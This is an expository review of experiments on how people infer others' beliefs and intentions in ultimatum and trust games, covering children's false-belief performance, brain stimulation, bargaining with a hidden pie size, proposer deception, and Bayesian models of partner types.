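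Each child also did a false-belief task much like the story of Maxi's chocolate. The pass rate rose from 9% in the youngest class to 73% in the oldest. In the oldest class, proposers who passed offered 3.7 stickers on average and those who failed offered 1.7. The difference between passers and failers remained after the researchers allowed for age. Children who were better at identifying how a story character would feel did not make larger offers. Takagishi and colleagues suggest that a child may know a low offer will make her classmate angry without realising that he will refuse it as a result.

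Schug and colleagues simplified the game for 104 children by giving each pair only two erasers. The proposer could keep both, share them equally or give both away. Proposers who passed the false-belief task again offered more, although the evidence was weaker after adjusting for age, sex and how well the children got on (p = 0.07).

These larger offers could come from better predictions of refusal or from greater generosity. Results from dictator games with children, where the recipient cannot refuse, favour better prediction. Schug and colleagues cite two studies in which children who passed a false-belief task gave no more than those who failed, and another in which the children who passed gave fewer stickers.

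In both studies, children who passed refused unfair offers less often, though neither difference quite reached statistical significance (p = 0.059 and p = 0.064). Takagishi and colleagues suspect that children who understood their classmate's point of view accepted low offers to avoid damaging the friendship. In an experiment by Castelli and others, which Schug and colleagues describe, the partner was virtual, so there was no friendship to protect, and children who could pass refused more often.

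In both Japanese studies, children who failed the false-belief task still refused unfair offers. Children therefore do not need to understand false beliefs to refuse, and a simple dislike of getting less may be enough. Refusing was especially easy in the eraser game, where a child whose partner kept both erasers lost nothing by pushing the lever. Of the 25 children in that position, 8 pushed it.

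A child may still recognise that her partner was mean on purpose before she can pass a false-belief task. Neither study could show whether these children took intentions into account, because neither compared deliberate offers with unavoidable ones. Berna Güroğlu and colleagues made that comparison with participants aged 10, 13, 15 and 20. The younger participants were more likely than the older ones to refuse an unfair offer even when the proposer had no choice, so the tendency to excuse such proposers seems to keep developing through adolescence.

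### Disrupting judgements about intention

Panico, Ferrara and colleagues (2024), in *The involvement of rTPJ in intention attribution during social decision making*, studied this habit in adults. They used magnetic pulses to disrupt the right temporoparietal junction, a brain region near the ear that is often active when people think about what others intend. If the region helped with decisions in general, the pulses should affect responses to every kind of offer. If it helped people judge fairness, the pulses should increase refusals of all 8–2 offers. If it helped people recognise that the proposer had no choice, the pulses should increase refusals only of no-alternative offers.

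Twenty-six female students played as responders. Each recorded a short video introducing herself and watched one from her supposed partner, a student at another university. The partner didn't exist, and a computer made the offers. As each offer appeared, participants received half a second of pulses over either the target region or, for comparison, the top of the head. The main analysis covered the 19 women who said afterwards that they had felt they were playing with another person.

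These women refused more no-alternative offers when the pulses targeted the temporoparietal junction. The pulses did not significantly change how often they refused fair offers or 8–2 offers that the proposer could have avoided. Panico and colleagues expected this pattern if the region helps people judge intentions. Earlier stimulation experiments with the standard game had found no effect on responders. Panico and colleagues argue that responders need to think less about intentions in the standard game, because the proposer can always offer more.

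An earlier brain-imaging study complicates this interpretation because it found more activity in the same region when people refused no-alternative offers. If the region simply helped people excuse the proposer, one would expect more activity when they accepted. The researchers argue that refusing someone who had no choice is hard to justify and so takes more thought about the other person. That is plausible, but it means that both high activity and disrupted activity accompany refusals.

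In an exploratory analysis, Panico and colleagues found that the seven women who doubted they had a partner refused no-alternative offers more often than the believers did, but treated other offers much the same. This may be because a responder can excuse a proposer only if she thinks the proposer exists. Panico and colleagues also suggest that the doubters were trying to maximise their own return, but refusing coins would not achieve that.

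The finding is weak evidence in any case. The group was tiny, and the researchers compared it with the believers on several kinds of offer, although they hadn't designed the experiment for that comparison. They also asked about belief only at the end, so a run of unpleasant offers may have caused the doubts.

### Human and machine partners

The doubters' behaviour and a 2003 experiment by Alan Sanfey and colleagues, summarised by Panico and colleagues, are both compatible with the idea that people hold a human responsible for an offer when he had a choice and excuse him when he didn't, although the two results seem to conflict. Sanfey's participants refused very low offers, such as $1 or $2, significantly more often from a human than from a computer. They knew in advance which kind of partner they had, and they played the standard game, in which a human proposer could always have offered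 more. The doubters' extra refusals, however, involved offers that a real proposer couldn't have improved, so a human partner would have had an excuse.

Believing that a partner is human also affects brain activity. Frith and Singer (2008), in *The role of social cognition in decision making*, describe an experiment in which people played the Ultimatum Game or a prisoner's dilemma with partners they believed were either human or a computer choosing at random. Regions associated with mentalizing were more active when people believed their partner was human, although both kinds of partner played identically. Frith and Singer caution that these findings don't show how thinking about a partner's mind changes how people play.

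People may expect more of a language model than of a computer that chooses at random. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) investigated this with 72 students in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, but used a number-guessing game rather than the Ultimatum Game. Three players each chose a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever came closest to two-thirds of the average won £3. Players who expect others to reason further ahead should choose lower numbers, and if everyone reasons all the way, they all choose zero. The game involves no offers, so the experiment shows what people expect a model to do, but not how they would interpret a low offer from one.

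The students chose 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. The share choosing zero rose from 4.2% against students to 15.3% against the models. Of the 11 students who chose zero against the models, six said they expected the models to reason their way to zero, and four expected them to cooperate so that all three players would share the prize.

The difference in averages is less certain than the rise in zeros. Everyone played against humans first, so some students may have chosen lower numbers later because they had thought about the game for longer. In one of the four sessions, the human version of this game was the first task, and without that session the difference in averages was no longer statistically significant. The students also played in April 2024, and people may expect something different from today's much stronger models.

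The students who chose zero expected too much of the models they faced. Barak and Costa-Gomes gave both models the same task, and each chose 50. These students still won, because any number below 50 wins against two players who choose 50.

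## When the responder suspects cheating

In most real bargaining, the responder doesn't know the size of the pie, so she can't tell what share of it she is getting. Huang, Kessler and Niederle (2025), in *Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed*, point out that sellers rarely know the most a buyer would pay, and buyers rarely know a seller's costs. Economists study this by telling only the proposer how big the pie is. A proposer with 20 coins can then offer 5, and if the responder thinks he has only 10, she will mistake the offer for an even split.

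### Hiding behind a small pie

Klempt and Pull (2009), in *Generosity, Greed and Gambling*, ran a game of this kind with students in Jena. The pie was €20 with a two-thirds chance and €8 otherwise. Responders knew these chances but not which pie had come up. The 32 proposers each chose an offer for both pie sizes, and on average they offered 43% of the small pie and 33% of the large one. For 41% of proposers, the share offered was more than ten percentage points lower for the large pie than for the small one, which Klempt and Pull call hiding greed.

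Most of the hiding seems to have been aimed at a responder who would see the offer and judge it. When other students divided the same two pies as dictators, only 12% of them cut the share this much, and 9% did so in a third version where the responder had to accept or refuse without seeing the offer. If people simply shared less of a larger sum, whether or not anyone could see its size, we would expect these percentages to be higher.

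Guth, Huck and Ockenfels (1996), in *Two-level ultimatum bargaining with incomplete information*, found similar behaviour with three players. The first player offered a sum to the other two, who then played an ultimatum game to divide it. Most first players with the large pie offered two-thirds of the small pie, which is what a fair-minded first player with the small pie would have offered.

Responders in these games at least knew which pie sizes were possible. In *Information in Ultimatum Games*, Croson (1996) told some responders nothing about the size of a $10 pie. Proposers offered them $3.57 on average, compared with $4.50 for responders who knew the size. Despite the lower offers, the uninformed responders refused 4% of the time, compared with 7% for the informed ones.

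Croson also ran both versions with offers stated as percentages. A responder who didn't know the size of the pie still knew her share, though not how much money it came to, so the proposer couldn't pass off a small share as a large one. With offers stated this way, keeping the size of the pie secret lowered the average offer only from $4.20 to $3.92, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This fits the idea that proposers offer less when the responder can't tell how small her share is.

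The proposer can also hide what the pie is worth to him. Kim, Moser and Kagel (1996), in *Fairness in Ultimatum Games with Asymmetric Information and Asymmetric Payoffs*, had players divide 100 chips that were worth three times as much to one player as to the other. If the chips are worth more to the proposer, he has to give the responder 75 of them to split the money equally. An offer of 50 looks equal but earns him three times as much as it earns her. According to *Deception and False Expectations*, proposers made up for the difference only when the responder had full information. In another version, only the responder knew what the chips were worth to both players, so a proposer could make an unequal offer without realising it. Responders were significantly more likely to refuse an unequal split of the money when it was intentional than when it was clearly unintentional.

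In a 1993 experiment that Croson describes, Michael Mitzkewitz and Rosemarie Nagel compared two ways of bargaining over a pie whose size only the proposer knew. In the offer game, the proposer named the responder's amount, so she knew her own gain but not his. In the demand game, he named the amount he wanted for himself, so she knew his gain but not hers. Players behaved quite differently in the two games, although theory predicts nearly the same outcome. Mitzkewitz and Nagel did not compare either game with one in which both players knew the pie's size, so their results don't show how much the secrecy mattered.

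Huang and her colleagues made the comparison more systematically. Their proposers were buyers who valued a good at either 70 or 90 units, and their responders were sellers who could produce it at a cost of 10 or 30. The pie was the buyer's value minus the seller's cost. In all, 374 people played 30 rounds with changing partners, in four versions that differed in who knew the other player's figure. In the last ten rounds, proposers who valued the good at 90 offered about 7 units less if the responder didn't know this, which brought their offers close to those of proposers who valued it at 70. The average gap between the two players' shares was 10% of the pie when both knew both figures, 21% when only the proposer did and 25% when neither knew the other's. Responders refused between 11 and 14% of offers throughout.

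### An offer of 5 from an unknown pie

A simple example shows how suspicion could lead to a refusal. Suppose the pie is 10 or 20 coins with equal chance, and only the proposer knows which. Honest proposers offer half, and hiders always offer 5. An offer of 5 can therefore come from any proposer with 10 coins or from a hider with 20. If the responder believes that a fraction h of proposers are hiders, Bayes' rule puts the chance that the pie is really 20 at

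0.5h / (0.5h + 0.5) = h / (1 + h).

If she thinks 40% are hiders, the chance is 0.4 / 1.4, or about 0.29. If she thinks 90% are, it is 0.9 / 1.9, or about 0.47.

The responder gets 5 coins if she accepts. If the pie is 10, the proposer also gets 5, but if it is 20, he gets 15 and she ends up 10 behind. Under the inequity-aversion formula, accepting is worth 5 − 10αp, where α measures how much she minds being behind and p is the probability she assigns to the pie secretly being 20. Refusing is worth 0, so she refuses if p is above 1 / (2α).

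| Share of proposers she thinks are hiders | Believed chance of a hidden 20 | If α is 1.5 (refuses above 1/3) | If α is 4 (refuses above 1/8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.29 | Accepts | Refuses |
| 90% | 0.47 | Refuses | Refuses |

An onlooker who knows that α is 1.5 can infer from a refusal that the responder thinks more than half of proposers are hiders. If α is 4, he can infer only that she thinks more than one in seven are. If he doesn't know α, he faces the identification problem again, because either strong suspicion or a strong dislike of being behind could explain the refusal. If the four kinds of responder in the table are equally common, a refusal raises the probability that she holds the more suspicious belief from one-half to two-thirds.

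Even then, she suspects rather than believes that the proposer is cheating her. Half of all proposers have 10 coins, so even a responder who thinks every proposer is a hider would put the chance of a hidden 20 at only one-half. The responder who thinks 40% are hiders and has an α of 4 thinks the offer is probably an honest half, but she refuses it because she isn't willing to take a 2/7 chance of ending up far behind.

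Accepting the offer doesn't show that she trusts the proposer either. If her α is below 1, she would take the 5 coins no matter how many hiders she thought there were.

### What responders believe about the pie

In practice, responders often seem to suspect too little. Croson asked responders who hadn't been told the size of the pie to guess it, after they had answered the offer but before they were paid. Excluding one who guessed $50, they guessed $7.46 on average, although the pie was $10. The average offer of $3.57 is 48% of $7.46 but only 36% of $10, so a typical responder probably thought she was getting about half. Her underestimate made the proposer look fairer than he was. Since the offer was her main clue to the size of the pie, she may have based her guess on the assumption that proposers usually offer about half.

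After the last round, Huang and her colleagues paid responders who hadn't known the proposer's value to review the offers from their final ten rounds and estimate how likely each was to have come from a proposer with the lower value. More accurate estimates earned more money. When neither player knew the other's figure, responders greatly overestimated that likelihood for offers between 25 and 45 units. Huang and her colleagues describe this as giving proposers "the benefit of the doubt".

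One explanation they propose is that responders who dislike inequality want to believe that an offer is fair, because they can then take the money without minding the split. If so, beliefs depend on wants, whereas the example above treats them as independent. A responder with an α of 4 has more to gain from trusting the proposer than one with an α of 1.5. However, these responders gave their estimates after playing all 30 rounds, so some may have been justifying their earlier decisions to accept. Fehr and Schmidt's formula also poorly predicted how play would change with the players' information, so the example is more useful for illustrating the inference than for predicting real refusals.

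Responders also seem to care about what the proposer knows. When a responder had the higher cost of 30 and didn't know the proposer's value, she was 14 percentage points more likely to accept a given offer if the proposer didn't know her cost. He might have thought her cost was 10 and the offer was fair, so she had less reason to think he meant her gain to be small.

The Jena responders had to answer all 19 possible offers, and a few of them gave clearer evidence of what they believed. Of the 32 responders, 22 refused at least one offer. Four of these refused some offers between €5 and €7 but accepted a lower one that could have been a fair share of the €8 pie. These answers make sense if the offer changed their belief about the size of the pie. An offer of €4 could be half of €8, but a proposer with only €8 is unlikely to offer €6, so an offer of €6 probably comes from the €20 pie. A responder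 who held the same belief about the pie at every offer would have no reason to accept €4 and refuse €6.

### Lies and punishment

A proposer who offers 5 coins out of 20 without comment misleads the responder only if she infers that the pie is smaller. He could also lie and tell her that the pie is 10. Kriss, Nagel and Weber (2013) compared these two kinds of deception in *Implicit vs. explicit deception in ultimatum games with incomplete information*. Dishonesty was very common overall, and proposers deceived more when they had to make a statement about the pie, particularly when the stakes were larger, although one might expect people to avoid an outright lie when the offer alone could mislead. The effect reversed when proposers could add a promise to be truthful.

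Understating the pie was also common in *The value of lies in an ultimatum game with imperfect information*, where proposers could send the responder a statement about its size that she couldn't check. About 88.5% of proposers understated it, by 20.5% on average, so a responder who assumed that nine in ten were hiding something would have been about right. But most of these proposers didn't exploit the lie as fully as the hiders in the example. Their offers were only 19 cents lower for each dollar they concealed, so someone who had $10 and claimed to have $8 would offer about 38 cents less than someone who reported the full $10.

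*Deception and Retribution in Repeated Ultimatum Bargaining* (Boles, Croson and Murnighan, 2000) reports an experiment on what happens when responders discover a lie. In it, 110 pairs of business students exchanged messages and offers by computer. Each pair first played two rounds, with pies of $27 and $47. Some responders knew the size of each pie, while others knew only that it was between $10 and $50. The experimenters then told some of the uninformed responders how large the earlier pies had been, and every pair played two more rounds, with pies of $25 and $13. A responder who refused an offer received a small fixed sum, which was $5 in the third round.

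Of the 74 proposers whose responders didn't know the size of the pie, 25 lied or misled them about it in the first two rounds. In the third round, responders treated the exposed liars very differently from the other proposers.

| Proposer's conduct in rounds 1 and 2 | Were those pies revealed? | Number of pairs | Average offer in round 3 | Offers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | Yes | 11 | 50% | 36% |
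| Deceptive | No | 14 | 45% | 81% |
| Not deceptive | Yes | 30 | 47% | 77% |
| Not deceptive | No | 19 | 45% | 82% |

The exposed liars offered half of the new pie on average, but responders accepted offers from only 4 of the 11. Responders who had learned of a lie earned $6.45 on average in this round, compared with $11.05 for those who were deceived and never found out. The groups are small, and the evidence that exposure mattered more for liars than for honest proposers is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

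These responders may have been punishing the lie they knew about, or they may have suspected another one, since they still couldn't see the new pie. Boles and colleagues favour the first explanation. About 20% of the deceived responders voiced doubts in the third round, whether or not they had learned of the lie. If learning of it had made responders more suspicious of the new offer, we would expect those who knew to voice more doubts than those who didn't. But people don't say everything they suspect, and with 25 pairs only a large difference would show up.

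Across all four rounds, responders voiced doubts 12% of the time if they never learned the size of the pies, 7% if they learned it later and 1% if they knew it from the start. They voiced more doubt about proposers who lied more (a correlation of 0.41), so their doubts had some basis. Responders may have picked up clues from the messages that the offers alone would not have given them.

### What players think is expected of them

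A responder is likely to feel cheated only if she thinks the proposer owed her more. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Social comparisons in ultimatum bargaining*, found that telling responders the size of the pie led to higher offers and more refusals. Telling them the average offer that other responders received had about the same effects. They conclude that people dislike departures from a norm of equal treatment.

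Such a norm depends on what people think others believe. A normative expectation is a player's belief that other people think she should follow a norm and may punish her if she doesn't. An empirical expectation is her belief that other people follow it. Cristina Bicchieri and Alex Chavez tested how adults act on these expectations when the responder lacks information. In *Fairness Norms and Theory of Mind in an Ultimatum Game* (2014), Castelli, Massaro and colleagues repeated the experiment with 102 Italian schoolchildren aged about 8 to 11.

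The proposer had ten tokens, which the children could exchange for sweets or stickers. He could choose a 5–5 split, choose an 8–2 split in his own favour, or let a coin decide between them. Each child played three versions. In the full-information version, the responder could see whether the proposer had chosen the split or used the coin. In the private version, she didn't know that the coin was an option. In the limited version, she knew about the coin but couldn't tell whether he had used it.

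| Version | Proposers who used the coin | Proposers who chose 8–2 | Responders who refused 8–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 57% | 10% | 80% if chosen, 76% if decided by the coin |
| Private | 29% | 27% | 86% |
| Limited | 45% | 20% | 76% |

Most children thought that others shared their idea of fairness. 88% of responders and 83% of proposers said that the majority of responders considered the 5–5 split fair, but only 9% and 14% said the same of 8–2. Most also thought that the majority considered the coin fair. A proposer who chose 8–2 therefore probably knew that he was breaking a norm. In the limited version he could also hope that the responder would blame the coin. The children took only modest advantage of this, while the adults in the earlier experiment chose 8–2 more often than 5–5 when they had the same opportunity.

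In the limited version, about half of the children's 8–2 offers were deliberate and the rest came from the coin, so a responder who wanted to punish only deliberate unfairness would have had a hard decision. Only 18% of the adults refused 8–2 in this version, which suggests that they allowed for bad luck. The children refused about as often as in the version where they knew the coin had decided, although 96% of them considered the coin fair in that version. Those who refused an 8–2 split from the coin explained that they wanted the same number of tokens or that it was unfair for the other child to have more, and neither reason requires suspecting the proposer. Performance on false-belief tasks also made no clear difference to the children's decisions.

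The children refused just as often in the full-information version, where they had nothing to suspect, as in the limited version. This rules out suspicion as the main explanation for their refusals, though an onlooker who saw only the limited version could easily have inferred it.

### Evidence that a responder feels cheated

A responder who believes she is being cheated thinks that the pie is larger than the offer suggests, and that the proposer knows this and wants to pass off a small share as a fair one. Her refusal alone doesn't show that she holds either belief. An observer needs more information about what she knew, what she would have done in other situations, and how she explains her decision.

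If the responder knew that the pie was 10 coins, suspicion of hidden money can't explain why she refused 5. It can explain her refusal only if she was unsure of the pie's size, had some reason to think it could be larger, and thought the proposer knew more than she did. A responder who believes the proposer is equally ignorant may think the offer is too low, but she can't think he is hiding anything.

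The most useful comparison is with a known pie. Suppose the same responder accepts 5 coins out of a known 10 but refuses 5 when the pie might be 20. Her uncertainty about the pie must have caused the refusal, but if she strongly dislikes being behind, even a small doubt could have been enough. The onlooker can check this by offering her 4 coins out of a known 10. If her α is 4, the offer is worth 4 − 4 × 2 = −4 to her, and she refuses it. If her α is 1.5, it is worth 4 − 1.5 × 2 = 1, and she accepts. Of the four kinds of responder in the example, only the one with an α of 1.5 who thinks 90% of proposers are hiders would accept this offer and refuse 5 from the unknown pie.

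Her answers to other offers can also help show whether she suspects cheating, especially if she refuses an offer after accepting a lower one, as the four Jena responders did. But most suspicious people will not show this pattern, so its absence is only weak evidence that she isn't suspicious.

What the responder says is also evidence, preferably if she says it before she learns the size of the pie. It is better to ask her how large she thinks the pie is, because asking whether the proposer cheated her might put the idea in her head. She should be able to answer with a probability, since the suspicious responder in the example isn't certain and would put the chance of a hidden 20 at 47%. If she says only that she wanted an equal share, as the children did, that is evidence against her suspecting cheating. What she says is more convincing when it agrees with her choices with a known pie.

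Even strong evidence that a responder feels cheated doesn't show that the proposer cheated her. In the example, the suspicious responder with an α of 1.5 refuses every offer of 5, whether the pie is 10 or 20. If only 40% of proposers are actually hiders, five out of every seven of those offers are honest halves. A more trusting responder with the same α accepts them all, but hiders take advantage of her two times in seven, and she can't tell which. An onlooker who has seen the offer learns nothing more about the pie from her response, unless she had other evidence, such as a message from the proposer.

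An onlooker who has seen the pie, and so knows the offer really was half, may make the opposite mistake of ruling out suspicion as the responder's reason for refusing, because he forgets that she didn't know this.

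## How onlookers infer the players' beliefs

An onlooker who knows more than a player has to set that knowledge aside to work out what the player believes. *Mentalizing in an economic games context is associated with enhanced activation* (Chang, Armaos and colleagues, 2023) tested this with false-belief stories like the one about Maxi's chocolate, but about people playing economic games. Some stories used the Ultimatum Game and others the trust game, in which an investor can send money to a partner, the experimenter triples it, and the partner decides how much to send back.

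### Stories about mistaken players

In every story, one player ends up with all or most of the money, but greed is not always the reason. He may have pressed the wrong button, misunderstood the game or given his winnings to charity, or there may have been a computer error. The reader learns the reason, but the other player may see only the result.

Chang, Warns and colleagues (2022) give an example in a preprint of the same title. John and Mark start a trust game with €10 each. John sends Mark all his money, which leaves Mark with €40, and Mark donates everything to charity. "John sees nothing was transferred back and sighs." The reader then chooses whether John probably believes that Mark is "a generous individual" or "a selfish person". John doesn't know about the donation, so he presumably thinks Mark is selfish.

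A later paper on the same experiment, *The impact of incidental anxiety on the neural signature of mentalizing*, gives another trust-game story. Eline sends all of her €15 to Kostas, who now has €60. He wrongly thinks that she has €60 too, so he sends nothing back, and she hides her face in her hands. The correct answer is that Eline thinks Kostas is greedy, and the incorrect one is that she thinks he is confused. Kostas really is confused, so a reader who answers from what they know, instead of what Eline knows, will get the question wrong, making the same mistake as a child who says that Maxi will look in the drawer.

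John and Eline think their partners are selfish, but they have no reason to think they are being cheated, because they know how much money their partners have and the rules allow a partner to keep it all. Similarly, if a proposer in the Ultimatum Game meant to offer 5 coins but pressed the button for 1, the responder would probably think he was greedy, but not that he had hidden anything. In a story that tests whether onlookers can recognise a suspicion of cheating, the responder would have to not know the size of the pie and have some reason to think it was larger than it was.

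John's belief is false but reasonable. Suppose 30 partners in 100 keep everything because they are selfish, and another 2 return nothing because of a mistake or a donation. An investor who gets nothing back should put the chance that his partner is selfish at 30/32, or about 94%. The reader knows John's belief is false only because the story mentions the donation. An onlooker who saw only the transfers would probably make the same mistake.

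### Asking for a payoff instead

Participants could also get these questions wrong because they didn't understand the game. Chang and colleagues therefore included control stories that asked about a payoff instead of a belief. In one, Olivia and Henry have €10 each, Olivia sends Henry half her money, and he returns nothing. Participants choose whether Olivia now has €0 or €5. Answering requires knowing the rules and doing some arithmetic, but not thinking about what either player believes. Participants also read stories about everyday life, with questions about either a character's beliefs or what had happened.

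Thirty-nine people took the test in a brain scanner. They had 10 seconds to read each story and up to 7 seconds to choose between two answers, and they earned 20 cents for each correct answer. Beforehand, they took a quiz on the rules and had to get at least 66% of the practice questions right. The main test had 96 questions in blocks of three, and a message before each block told participants whether to expect questions about beliefs or outcomes.

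The researchers analysed results from 37 people, leaving out one who moved too much in the scanner and one who gave too many wrong answers. Participants averaged about 95% accuracy on both the game stories and the everyday ones. On belief questions, the two kinds of story did not differ significantly in accuracy or response time, although both differences were close to significant (p = 0.056 and p = 0.064). Participants were less accurate at calculating payoffs than at answering outcome questions about everyday life, probably because only the payoffs required arithmetic.

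Belief questions also produced more brain activity than outcome questions in the left temporoparietal junction and the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, an area near the midline at the front of the brain. This was true for both kinds of story, during both reading and answering. Arithmetic can't explain the overlap, since the everyday control questions didn't involve any. But the belief questions were about mistaken beliefs, so some of the activity could reflect the effort of ignoring what the reader knows. Stories in which the player's belief is correct would help to separate that effort from inferring the belief itself.

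The overlap did not include the right temporoparietal junction, the region that Panico and colleagues disrupted with magnetic pulses. That region responded to beliefs in the everyday stories, but its response in the game stories was too weak to pass the main statistical test. Its connection with the left side was stronger when people read belief stories of both kinds. The experiment therefore supports the idea that a broad network helps people think about players' beliefs, but it provides only indirect evidence about the right temporoparietal junction.

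The data came from a larger experiment on anxiety, in which participants faced the threat of mild electric shocks in half of the blocks. Chang and colleagues accounted for the threat in their analysis, and it had no significant effect on accuracy.

### Watching without a stake

When people play a game in a scanner, researchers can't easily separate activity related to the other player's mind from activity related to money, strategy or fairness. Asking an observer to punish unfair players only partly solves this problem, because she still has to decide what counts as unfair and whether punishment is worth the cost. Chang's readers earned 20 cents for a correct answer regardless of how the characters fared, so someone who hates inequality and someone who doesn't mind it should both answer that John thinks Mark is selfish.

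Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't show what people think about when they play. They suspect that readers imagine how they would act in the player's position, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

A score of 95% is also less informative than it looks. Someone who knew 90% of the answers and guessed the rest would reach it, since half of guesses are right. More importantly, if the less flattering answer was usually correct, participants might have learned to pick it without considering what the player knew, especially as they were told after each answer whether it was right. When the researchers later asked about strategies, some participants said they had used one. Accounting for this didn't significantly change the results, but people may not notice or mention every shortcut they use.

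With scores this high, the test does little to show which participants are better at mentalizing. A choice between two answers also doesn't show how confident participants are, or what they would have said without those options. If asked an open question about Eline, a participant might have answered that Eline regretted her own decision.

The characters are also invented, so the correct answer is the one the researchers consider most plausible. A real investor in John's place might suspect a computer error. Real players are much harder to predict, as Hyndman and colleagues found when outside observers tried to forecast a player's moves. One reason may be that stories supply the relevant facts, while observers of a real game have to infer them from the players' choices.

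### Inferring a motive from two choices

Quillien, Tooby and Cosmides (2023), in *Rational inferences about social valuation*, studied how much people can infer from choices alone. They recruited 100 people online and 100 from a university, all in the United States, and analysed the answers of 63 from the online group and 67 from the university group. They excluded most of the others for failing attention checks.

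Each participant saw two choices by each of ten partners. In every choice, the partner could take a sum of money for herself or give a different sum to the participant. The participant then estimated how likely the partner was to give in five other choices. The partners were simulated and no real money changed hands, but participants imagined that each partner was an acquaintance. They were therefore imagined recipients rather than outsiders, although they had no moves to make.

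The researchers compared these predictions with those of an ideal Bayesian observer, a model that makes the best possible use of the evidence, given certain assumptions about how people behave. The model assumes that a partner values an outcome at

U = own payoff + w × participant's payoff

where w is the weight she puts on the participant's money. With a w of 0.5, for example, she values a dollar for the participant as much as 50 cents for herself. She gives whenever w is greater than the sum she could take divided by the sum she could give. The model also allows for small errors in how she compares the two sums.

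The observer starts with a range of plausible values for w and uses Bayes' rule to revise their probabilities after each choice.

Suppose a partner gives the participant $31 when she could have taken $12. Ignoring errors, her w must be above 12/31, or about 0.39. To give $30 when she could take $27, she would need a w above 27/30, or 0.9. The starting probabilities follow a bell curve centred on 0.55 with a standard deviation of 1.01, so the chance of a w above 0.39 is about 56%, and the chance of one above 0.9 is about 36%. After seeing the first choice, the observer should raise the probability that she would give the $30 from 36% to 0.36 / 0.56, or about 65%.

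The researchers chose the sums so that partners with the same totals could have very different motives. The generous partners A and E both gave up $14 overall and gave the participant $125. The selfish partners F and J both took $60 and denied the participant $35.

| Partner | One choice | The other choice | Model's estimate of w |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Gave $29 instead of taking $29 | Gave $96 instead of losing $15 | 1.53 |
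| E | Gave $35 instead of taking $5 | Gave $90 instead of taking $9 | 1.04 |
| F | Took $50 instead of giving $29 | Took $10 instead of giving $6 | 0.36 |
| J | Took $1 instead of giving $35 | Took $59 instead of giving nothing | −0.49 |

Partner J took $1 when the participant could have had $35, so the model infers that she would rather the participant got less. Partner F also took the money both times, but giving would have cost her much more, so she may still care somewhat about the participant.

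People's average predictions closely matched the model's, with correlations of 0.978 in the online group and 0.988 in the university group. The typical online participant's own predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the model's. Among both generous and selfish partners, participants expected more generosity from those to whom the model gave a higher w, so they weren't just assuming that generous partners would keep giving and selfish ones would keep taking. They were also angrier at selfish partners with a lower estimated w, even though all the selfish partners had taken and denied the same totals. Gratitude depended mainly on whether the partner had given the money.

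The match shows that people revised their expectations sensibly, but not that the expectations were accurate. The partners were simulated, so they made no real later choices to check the predictions against. Quillien and colleagues also based the model's starting probabilities on what the university group expected from partners they knew nothing about. A group with unrealistic expectations could therefore match the model well and still be wrong about real people. The researchers had originally planned to use starting probabilities based on how people play. That version fitted the online group's predictions fairly well, but not as closely.

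The experiment concerns what partners want. Partners know both sums and the participant can't refuse, so the model doesn't need to include partners' beliefs. Outside the experiment, an onlooker may have to consider beliefs too. Quillien and colleagues give the example of Alice, who doesn't share her cake with you. She might want you to stay hungry, or she might like you but care more about herself. She might also mistakenly think you are on a diet, in which case you could infer little from her choice about how much she cares. An onlooker who overlooked this possibility could mistake a generous person for a selfish one. Similarly, he could misjudge how much a responder minds inequality if he didn't know how large she thought the sum being split was.

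John makes a similar mistake when he infers a selfish motive from Mark's choice without knowing the reason for it. To understand John's reaction, the reader has to work out what he would infer about Mark from the transfer alone. Quillien's participants made such inferences themselves, while Chang's readers had to attribute one to somebody else. An experiment could combine the two tasks by showing onlookers a series of offers, varying what the responder knows about each one, and asking how likely she is to think the proposer is selfish, mistaken or hiding money. Their answers would show whether onlookers can track how a player's beliefs change with the evidence she has seen, which a choice between two answers about a single event can't show.

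## Computer models that infer a partner's type from offers

*Bayesian Model of Behaviour in Economic Games* (Ray, King-Casas and colleagues, 2008) presents a program that infers what its partner is like and uses the result to choose its next move. Quillien's ideal observer also used people's choices to infer what they wanted, but it only had to make predictions, while this program also has to plan its own moves. It starts with a list of types that the partner could be and a rule for how each type would choose. After observing a choice, it raises the probability of the types that were likely to make it, then picks a reply, taking the rest of the game into account.

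### Investors and trustees

Ray and colleagues used a ten-round version of the trust game, in which the investor receives $20 each round, and whatever he sends to the other player, the trustee, is tripled. A player's type consists of the α and β in Fehr and Schmidt's formula. To keep the calculations manageable, the researchers had the program treat every investor as purely selfish and allow trustees only two types, with a β of 0.3 or 0.7.

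These values lie on either side of 0.5, the point at which a player who is ahead doesn't mind whether she keeps money or gives it away. In the last round, a trustee with a β of 0.7 therefore shares and one with a β of 0.3 keeps everything. In earlier rounds the two types are harder to tell apart, because a selfish trustee may also return money to attract larger investments.

The program allows for mistakes too. It assumes that players follow a noisy choice rule called softmax, which gives the probability of choosing action a as

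P(a) = exp(Q(a) / T) / Σ exp(Q(b) / T)

Here Q(a) is the value the player expects from action a over the rest of the game, and the sum covers every available action b. The temperature T sets the amount of noise. At a temperature near 0, the player almost always takes the best action, and at a very high temperature, all actions are about equally likely. If one action is worth T less than another, the player picks it 1/e (about 37%) as often.

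Softmax supplies the probability that each type would make the observed choice. Bayes' rule then gives the new probability of each type:

P(type | action) = P(action | type) × P(type) / Σ P(action | other type) × P(other type)

The sum covers all the types on the list, including the one in question. After each round, the new probabilities become the starting point for the next.

In one simulated game, the investor initially considered the trustee equally likely to have a β of 0.3 or 0.7, and sent $15. The trustee returned $30, which raised the investor's probability for a β of 0.7 from 0.5 to about 0.75. By Bayes' rule, this repayment must have been about three times as likely from the more generous type under the investor's model. Sending the full $20 then became the investor's best move. But the trustee's β was 0.3, and it had returned the $30 only to encourage investment. When the trustee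 returned less in later rounds, the investor stopped sending large sums.

Ray and colleagues also used the program to classify 102 pairs of students who had already played the same game. For each pair, it searched for the types, starting beliefs and levels of strategic thinking that made the moves most probable. It classified 48% of trustees as cooperative in the pairs who played anonymously and 30% in the pairs who had met. Investors in the anonymous pairs got back 120% of what they had sent, compared with 109% for those who had met their trustee. These repayments fit the classification, but they are a weak check on it because the program had used them to classify the trustees.

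Simulated players allow a better check because their true types are known. The program usually identified whether a simulated trustee was cooperative, but it tended to overestimate how deeply they reasoned. A selfish trustee who repays generously at first looks much like one who thinks further ahead.

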